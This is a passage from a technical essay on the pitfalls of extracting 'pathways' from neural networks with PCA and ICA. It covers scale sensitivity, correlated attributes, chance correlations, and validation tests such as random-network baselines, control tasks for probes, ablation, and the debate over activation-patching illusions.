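Suppose the values of units 3 and 4 triple and the weights leaving them shrink to a third. The network gives exactly the same outputs, but the covariance matrix changes. Each of these units now has a variance of 9, so the total variance is 20. If the analyst doesn't standardise, the first principal component has loadings of about 0.03 on units 1 and 2 and 0.71 on units 3 and 4. Its scores are

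0.05*n* + 4.24*q*,

which is almost purely the question attribute. The table also includes a much smaller change, in which the values of units 3 and 4 rise by 10%:

| Units 3 and 4 multiplied by | Component | Share of variance | Correlation with negation | Correlation with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 45% | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 57% | 0.44 | 0.94 |
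| 1.1 | 2 | 43% | 0.90 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 10% | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Changing two units by 10% turns a pathway that appears to serve both attributes equally into one that mainly tracks questions. PCA is this sensitive because the two original variances, 2.2 and 1.8, are close.

Tripling the units separates the attributes, and standardising would mix them again, so standardising is not always the better choice. But PCA succeeds here only because the two attributes happen to have very different scales, which an analyst can't count on in a real network.

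Scale also affects how many components a cut-off keeps. With the original values, the 75% rule from the 2019 study keeps both components. After tripling, the first component alone explains 90% of the variance, so the same rule discards the second. The remaining pathway has a correlation of only 0.11 with negation, so the analyst might conclude that the network doesn't track negation.

ICA gives the same correlations before and after tripling if it uses both components, because whitening removes differences in scale. But if the analyst chooses the number of components by the 75% rule, ICA receives only the first and can't recover negation. Fiacco and colleagues chose the number this way in the essay study, though with a stricter cut-off of 95%.

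Recording more copies of a unit has the same effect on PCA as scaling up its activations. If the network had 18 units equal to *q* instead of two, their total variance would be 18, the same as for two tripled units, and PCA would give the same correlations. Standardising would not undo this, because every unit already has a variance of 1. Copies are common when an analyst places several layers of a residual stream side by side in one matrix. An attribute that enters the stream early may then get its own component mainly because the matrix contains more copies of it.

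### Correlations that disappear

In the four-unit example, negations and questions occur together slightly more often than by chance. The averages of the two pairs preserve this relation, with a correlation of 0.1. PCA and ICA both require the correlation between their scores to be exactly zero. Symmetric ICA achieves this by moving each pathway slightly away from the attribute it tracks.

The distortion grows with the correlation between the attributes, *r*. For symmetric ICA, the correlations with the matching attribute and the other one are

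(√(1 + *r*) + √(1 − *r*))/2 and (√(1 + *r*) − √(1 − *r*))/2.

| Correlation between attributes | ICA: matching attribute | ICA: other attribute | Averages: matching attribute | Averages: other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At 0.5, ICA roughly halves the correlation with the other attribute, which makes the pathways look more specialised than the units are. An analyst who compared the two pathways' scores would find no correlation and might conclude that the network's responses to negations and questions are unrelated.

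A stronger correlation can change which rotation ICA chooses. When *r* is 0.7, the attributes agree on 85% of sentences, so *n* − *q* is zero on most sentences and large on the rest. Its kurtosis is 3.67, compared with −1.04 for each component at 45°. If ICA chooses the rotation with the largest total absolute kurtosis, it returns the sum and the difference, the same mixtures as PCA. In this example, ICA switches to these mixtures at a correlation of about 0.55, though the threshold could differ with another measure of distance from a Gaussian.

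Some of the hidden relation can still show up in the squares of the scores. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) applied ICA to word embeddings and averaged *s*₁²*s*₂² for pairs of components, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the components' scores. For independent components with a variance of 1, the average would be 1. The average was 1.927 for a component for words such as "dishes" and "sauce" paired with one for words such as "beer" and "ale", even though their ordinary correlation was zero. It was 0.990 when the first component was paired with one for words such as "statesman" and "philosopher".

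Oyama and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the component with the highest value on their measure 69% of the time and one with a low value 27% of the time. The measure therefore captures some of the relation that ICA hides, though far from perfectly.

The average would be little help with a weak relation. For symmetric ICA in the four-unit example, it is 1/(1 − *r*²), which is 1.33 when *r* is 0.5 but only 1.01 when *r* is 0.1. It is also the same for *r* and −*r*, so it can't show whether two attributes tend to occur together or apart. Directly calculating the correlation between the attributes gives both its size and its sign.

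### Where to set the threshold

Analysts often report a link between a pathway and an attribute only if their correlation exceeds a threshold. With two pathways and two attributes, the four-unit example has four possible links:

| Threshold | PCA | Symmetric ICA | Averages of correlated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At a correlation threshold of 0.7, all three methods give two links. ICA and the averages link each attribute to its own pathway, while PCA links both attributes to the same pathway and leaves the other with none. At 0.8, PCA links neither attribute to a pathway, even though two units correlate perfectly with each attribute. The conclusion changes with the settings, as it did for the circuits that Mahale extracted from GPT-2 Small.

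### Alignments expected by chance

A low threshold also lets through links that have no basis in the network. In the essay study, Fiacco and colleagues used the same threshold, 0.2, for every comparison, while the number of essays ranged from 72 to 407. They don't report how many alignments would arise by chance, but we can estimate this from their published counts.

The standard test for a correlation *r* between two unrelated variables, measured on M inputs, uses

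*t* = *r*√(M − 2) / √(1 − *r*²).

For a correlation of 0.2 and 72 essays, *t* is 1.71. With 70 degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a value at least this large in either direction 9.2% of the time. The 72-essay comparison had 38 functional groups and 38 attribute groups, or 1,444 pairs, so chance would produce about 133 alignments (1,444 × 0.092). For the same correlation and 407 essays, *t* is 4.11 and the rate falls to about 0.005%. The 407-essay comparison had 125 functional groups and 114 attribute groups, or 14,250 pairs, but chance would produce fewer than one alignment.

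The same calculation for all six comparisons gives:

| Essays | Pairs of groups | Unrelated pairs above 0.2 | Expected chance alignments | Functional groups with at least one | Published important and aligned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1,444 | 9.2% | 133 | 37 of 38 | 13 |
| 144 | 4,284 | 1.6% | 70 | 44 of 68 | 22 |
| 260 | 6,016 | 0.12% | 7 | 7 of 64 | 25 |
| 275 | 9,460 | 0.09% | 8 | 8 of 110 | 29 |
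| 341 | 8,835 | 0.02% | 2 | 2 of 93 | 23 |
| 407 | 14,250 | 0.005% | 0.7 | 0.7 of 125 | 22 |

The published counts are not directly comparable with the chance figures, because a functional group also had to be important, meaning it correlated above 0.2 with the models' predictions, their errors or the difference between the models. But with 72 essays, almost any group would pass the alignment test, so passing it gives almost no information.

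Chance could also explain the results of the importance test in that comparison. If each group had three independent chances to exceed 0.2, about 9 of the 38 would pass both tests at random. With five chances, one for each model's predictions, one for each model's errors and one for the difference, about 14 would pass. Because these quantities overlap, the number expected by chance is probably between 9 and 14, and the published count was 13.

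Fiacco and colleagues recognise this comparison as an outlier and suggest that the small number of essays made it noisier. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) notes that ICA needs at least as many inputs as components. The comparison met this minimum, so the calculation could run, but that does not make the resulting correlations reliable.

A threshold that allowed about one chance alignment per comparison would be 0.39 for the 72 essays and 0.20 for the 407. The study's threshold happens to suit its largest sample. In the comparison with 341 essays, one functional group correlated at −0.20 with a group of word lists and at 0.22 with a group of clause relations. About two pairs would be expected to correlate that strongly by chance, so neither correlation is convincing alone. The correlation of 0.75 from the same comparison is far too large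 to be due to chance.

These estimates assume that every pair is unrelated, that the essays are independent and that the scores are close enough to Gaussian for the standard test to work. ICA looks for scores that are far from Gaussian, so the true rates could be somewhat higher or lower. The estimated numbers of functional groups with at least one alignment also assume that the pairs are independent of each other, but the expected numbers of alignments don't.

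The most doubtful assumption is that the essays are independent. They came from at most 18 prompts, and essays on the same prompt share a topic. Suppose a functional group and an attribute both depended only on the prompt, and all 18 prompts were equally common. The sample would then contain only 18 independent observations, and an unrelated pair would exceed 0.2 about 43% of the time. For attributes such as the prompt or the school's demographics, even the comparison with 407 essays could therefore contain many chance alignments.

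### Attributes that always occur together

More inputs of the same kind reduce chance alignments, but they can't separate attributes that never occur apart. Suppose every negated sentence in a sample is a question and every other sentence is a plain statement. Then *n* and *q* are identical columns. For any pathway score *t*, whatever method produced it,

corr(*t*, *n*) = corr(*t*, *q*).

In the four-unit network, all four units would also have identical activations. PCA, ICA and clustering would each put them in a single pathway, even though two units respond to negations and two to questions. Switching off each pair would show which one affects the output, but not which attribute it responds to.

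Attributes that almost always occur together are hard to separate. If their correlation is *r*, a pathway's correlations with them can differ by at most √(2(1 − *r*)). This is because the difference equals the covariance between the pathway's standardised score and *n* − *q*, where *n* and *q* are the standardised attributes, and that covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of *n* − *q*.

| Correlation between attributes | Sentences out of 400 where they differ | Largest possible difference |
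|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.99, all the evidence about which attribute a pathway tracks comes from two sentences. One unusual sentence could reverse the conclusion.

Regressing the pathway's score on both attributes and comparing their weights doesn't avoid the problem. If the attributes have a correlation of 0.99, estimating the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes takes about 50 times as many inputs. If the correlation is 1, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ all fit equally well.

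Fiacco and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of correlated attributes can't be separated after the fact without interventions. To address this, they also ran ICA on the attributes, but if two attributes always occur together, ICA can only put them in the same group. It therefore could not separate topic from school for essay prompts that only one school had used. The same limit applies to attributes that nobody recorded. If every question in a sample were short and every statement were long, a pathway that tracked short sentences perfectly would also correlate perfectly with questions, and an analyst who had not measured length would have no reason to suspect that the pathway tracked it.

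The analyst therefore needs inputs in which the attributes occur separately, and enough of them to affect the decomposition. Adding 20 negated statements and 20 plain questions to a set of 200 negated questions and 200 plain statements lowers the correlation between the attributes from 1 to 0.82. The sum *n* + *q* still accounts for 91% of the variance, so PCA with a 75% cut-off would keep only that component, which correlates at 0.95 with each attribute. Adding 200 of each missing type instead would reduce the correlation to zero. Symmetric ICA and averages of correlated units would then give each attribute its own pathway, but PCA could still return any rotation of the two, because their variances would be equal.

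## Testing a pathway before reading its correlations

Even when the attributes occur separately in the inputs, a pathway may result from chance patterns in the sample or from the extraction method. It may also have no effect on the network's output. An analyst can test for each problem before relying on the pathway's correlations.

### Two halves of the inputs

To see whether a pathway reappears, the analyst divides the inputs into two random halves and runs the whole extraction on each, including the choice of how many pathways to keep. The same pathway can have a different number in each half, so the analyst matches pathways by similarity. This can be the absolute correlation between loadings for components, since their signs are arbitrary, or Jaccard overlap for groups of units.

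Suppose each half gives three groups of ten units. Two groups that share *s* units have an overlap of *s*/(20 − *s*), so sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67:

| | Half 2: group a | Half 2: group b | Half 2: group c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1: group 1 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Half 1: group 2 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Half 1: group 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

Matching the most similar pair first joins 1 to a, which leaves 2 with b and gives an average overlap of 0.40. Joining 1 to b, 2 to a and 3 to c gives the highest total overlap, with an average of 0.50. With many pathways, the analyst can use the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the highest total. The algorithm would also find some overlap between random groups, so the analyst should run it on random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

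The average overlap of the unmatched pairs, 0.13 here, is another reference point. *Impact of automated ICA-based denoising of fMRI data in acute stroke patients* makes this comparison for 20 brain networks, checking each network's correlation with itself across two halves of the patients against its correlations with the other 19.

Components can match well in a single split by chance, so *The human vestibular cortex* repeated the split 50 times for every number of components from 1 to 60, and chose the number with the highest average correlation between matched components. This rule can still favour components that mix attributes. Suppose the four-unit network receives two sets of 200 sentences from a population where negations and questions have a correlation of 0.1. The first principal component would be the same mixture of the two attributes in both sets about 85% of the time, although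 every unit tracks only one of them.

An average overlap also gives every unit or connection equal weight. Méloux and colleagues found that their resampled circuits often overlapped poorly, but they suggest that weighting the connections might reveal a stable core.

### Repeated runs of ICA

ICA can give different components even on identical inputs. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011), in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*, explain that its measure of independence may have several local optima, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Neuroimaging researchers often check for this with a method called ICASSO:

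1. Run ICA many times, extracting K components each time.
2. Pool the components from all the runs and calculate the absolute correlation between every pair.
3. Repeatedly merge the most similar clusters of components until K clusters remain.
4. For each cluster, subtract its average similarity to components outside it from the average similarity within it.

The last step produces the stability index, I_q, which is the average similarity inside a cluster minus the average similarity between its components and those outside it. Fifty runs with ten components each would give 500 components in ten clusters. A cluster with an average similarity of 0.95 inside and 0.10 outside has an index of 0.85. If the average inside is only 0.55, the index falls to 0.45. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* cites earlier brain studies that counted a component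 as reliable if its index was above 0.8. *Sequential fear generalization and network connectivity in trauma exposed humans* ran ICA 50 times and identified the most central component of each cluster as the most stable version.

The meaning of the index depends on what changes between runs. If only the random start changes, a component that describes one unusual essay could appear every time and score close to 1. Resampling the inputs makes the test harder to pass. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* drew samples of 1,084 people with replacement from a group of the same size. A sample drawn this way omits any given person, or essay, about 37% of the time, so a component that depends on one essay would often disappear.

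### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over tokens. Some principal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

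Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove the correlations, as they acknowledge, but not necessarily the probe's success. They therefore propose repeating the full analysis on B random networks with the same architecture. If *b* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + *b*) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A pathway's score could be its highest absolute correlation with the attribute, as long as the analyst extracts new pathways from each random network.

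Méloux and colleagues tested probes against 100 random networks in each experiment. Sentiment probes did better than chance on every layer of the trained BERT, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random networks. Part-of-speech probes did so only on the middle layers. They also used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names, keeping the trained token embeddings and randomising only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers still explained 38%. Probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than those on the random ones.

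A trained network that fails this test may still contain the information. The test measures what training added, and random layers can already preserve much of the information in the input words. Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

### Random groups and shuffled attributes

Large groups can correlate with an attribute without forming a special pathway. Suppose every unit in a network has a correlation of 0.2 with negation and its remaining variation is independent noise. Averaging *g* units reduces the noise, so the correlation of the average with negation is

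0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.96/*g*).

The correlation is 0.54 for ten units chosen at random and 0.82 for 50, so a correlation of 0.8 would be unremarkable for a pathway of 50 units. The random groups should have the same number of units from each layer as the pathway, and similar variances.

For components, the equivalent comparison is a random rotation. In the four-unit example, the larger of the two components' correlations with negation was 0.74 for PCA and 0.999 for symmetric ICA. If the two standardised scores are rotated by a random angle, the larger correlation averages 0.90. About 94% of rotations give a larger correlation than PCA, and only about 6% give a larger one than ICA.

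To test for chance correlations, including those that come from searching many pathways, the analyst shuffles the attribute's values across inputs while leaving the pathway scores unchanged, then records the highest correlation with any pathway. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high that correlation tends to be by chance, without the assumptions behind the earlier estimate for the essay study.

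The shuffle has to preserve any other pattern that could explain the correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states would succeed when patched into a model. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position kept that pattern. All 50 probes did better than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

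For the same reason, the essay study would need shuffling within each prompt, which would preserve the link between topic and school.

### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe can learn a task that has little to do with how a network organises its information. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, created a control task by giving each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

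They predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model built from BiLSTM layers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network with at least one hidden layer:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
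| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, possibly because word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word's control label never changes, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be a trivial task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method reached 74.48% on a control task, which suggested low selectivity, although its other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because activations that clearly identify each word also make the random labels easier to learn.

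The 2019 pathway study could have checked its rank correlations with control tasks, in which a probe is trained to predict random word labels. Such a probe also has weights, and one pathway will match them best. A match between a pathway and a real word feature would mean little unless it were clearly closer than the best match for random labels.

### Suppressing the pathway

To test whether the network uses a pathway, the analyst suppresses it and measures behaviour that depends on the attribute alongside behaviour that doesn't. For a group of units, this can mean setting each activation to its average. For a component within one layer, the new activations are

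*x*′ = *x* − (*t* − *t̄*)*a*,

where *t* is the component's score, *t̄* is its average and *a* is its pattern across the units. A component that spans layers needs more care. Removing its contribution from an early layer also changes later layers, and subtracting the original contribution there could remove the same signal twice.

Suppose a network answers questions about sentences with these accuracies:

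| Suppressed | Negated sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 88% |
| Pathway | 60% | 85% |
| Random group of the same size | 84% | 83% |

Suppressing the pathway lowers accuracy on negated sentences by 27 points more than on other sentences. When the random group is suppressed instead, the difference is one point, so the pathway's larger effect is not just due to negated sentences being easier to disrupt.

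A pathway can fail this test because another route has the same effect, as with heads Y and Z in the earlier example. Méloux and colleagues analyse an equivalent case with two units and show that forcing one to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which reveals that the unit is connected. The analyst can therefore increase a pathway's activity as well as suppress it, and can suppress likely substitutes at the same time.

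### Effects through an inactive route

An intervention can also change behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a three-unit example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For an input *x*, the units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

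Consider the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines these two units. To patch along it, the analyst replaces only the amount of the activation vector that lies along *v*, using the amount from another input:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch gives the output for input 5 because the difference in unit 1 has activated unit 2, although unit 3 normally carries the signal. Suppression along *v* is misleading in the same way. If the average input is 3, moving input 5 to the average along *v* gives units of 4, −1 and 5 and an output of 3, as if this had removed the signal. Setting units 1 and 2 to their own averages instead leaves the output at 5.

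Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction along which patching has the intended effect. The aim was to transfer information about which name comes first and make the model give the wrong name. They searched the neurons of a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant, and the residual stream at the same depth. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% it reverses:

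| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The block turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on its output. Most of the result for the neurons depended on such directions. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name-mover heads do not use that part to compute where they attend. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random ones.

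Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to unit 3, which does carry the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. Unit 3's direction keeps just 20% of its effect, so the test would count it as an illusion too.

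That figure applies only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, which restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would increase the loss. The misleading direction also regains its full effect after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in the three units. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Removing the disconnected part therefore can't identify the genuine direction in this small network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes 768 numbers.

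Wu and colleagues also question whether the search found anything among the neurons, since patching the learned direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. A preference can fall by half without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so three effects of this size could reverse the preference. The two groups agree more about the residual stream, where the patch changed 74.8% of answers in one study and about 70% in the other.

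The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. If the question is whether the network normally uses the neurons to carry name order, the −8% result for the whole block is strong evidence that it doesn't. An analyst who finds an effect along a direction should also patch the whole set of units and report how often the answer changes.

### Correlations on new inputs

Choosing the pathway that correlates most strongly with an attribute makes the correlation look stronger than it is. With 100 inputs and 40 pathways unrelated to the attribute, the highest absolute correlation would average about 0.24. On 100 new inputs, the same pathway's correlation would average zero.

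The analyst should therefore use one set of inputs to choose the scaling, loadings, number of pathways, thresholds and links to test. For ICA, this set also supplies the filters that produce the scores. The analyst then applies these choices to a second set without extracting the pathways again. The sign of each link should also stay fixed, so a correlation of 0.3 in the first set and −0.3 in the second counts as a failure. If 30 links are tested on the second set and each has a 5% chance of passing at random, one or two will still pass on average.

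Random divisions can put closely related inputs in both sets. With essays, testing whether a correlation extends to new topics requires holding out whole prompts, because essays held out individually share their topics with the rest. Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The name-order experiment did use new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

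Held-out testing can also include a shuffled baseline. *Tensorial independent component analysis reveals social and reward networks* trained classifiers on two-thirds of the participants to distinguish people with depression from healthy people, and tested them on the rest. It then repeated the procedure with 10,000 random assignments of the diagnoses.

### When the tests disagree

A pathway can pass one test and fail another because each test addresses a different claim:

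| Case | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unit B in the six-unit network | Correlation with negation on new sentences | Suppression, because B has no outgoing connection |
| One of two units that copy the same input | Correlation with the input | Suppression, because the other unit is enough |
| The learned direction among GPT-2's neurons | Patching on new sentences, by change in preference | Patching the whole block |
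| A circuit for later years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Similar error to another circuit for the task | Reproducibility across settings, with an overlap of 0.086 |
| A mixture of negations and questions | Reproducibility in most pairs of samples | Comparison with random rotations |

A pathway could also pass every test and still have the wrong label, because none of the tests can separate attributes that always occur together, such as topic and school for some of the essay prompts.
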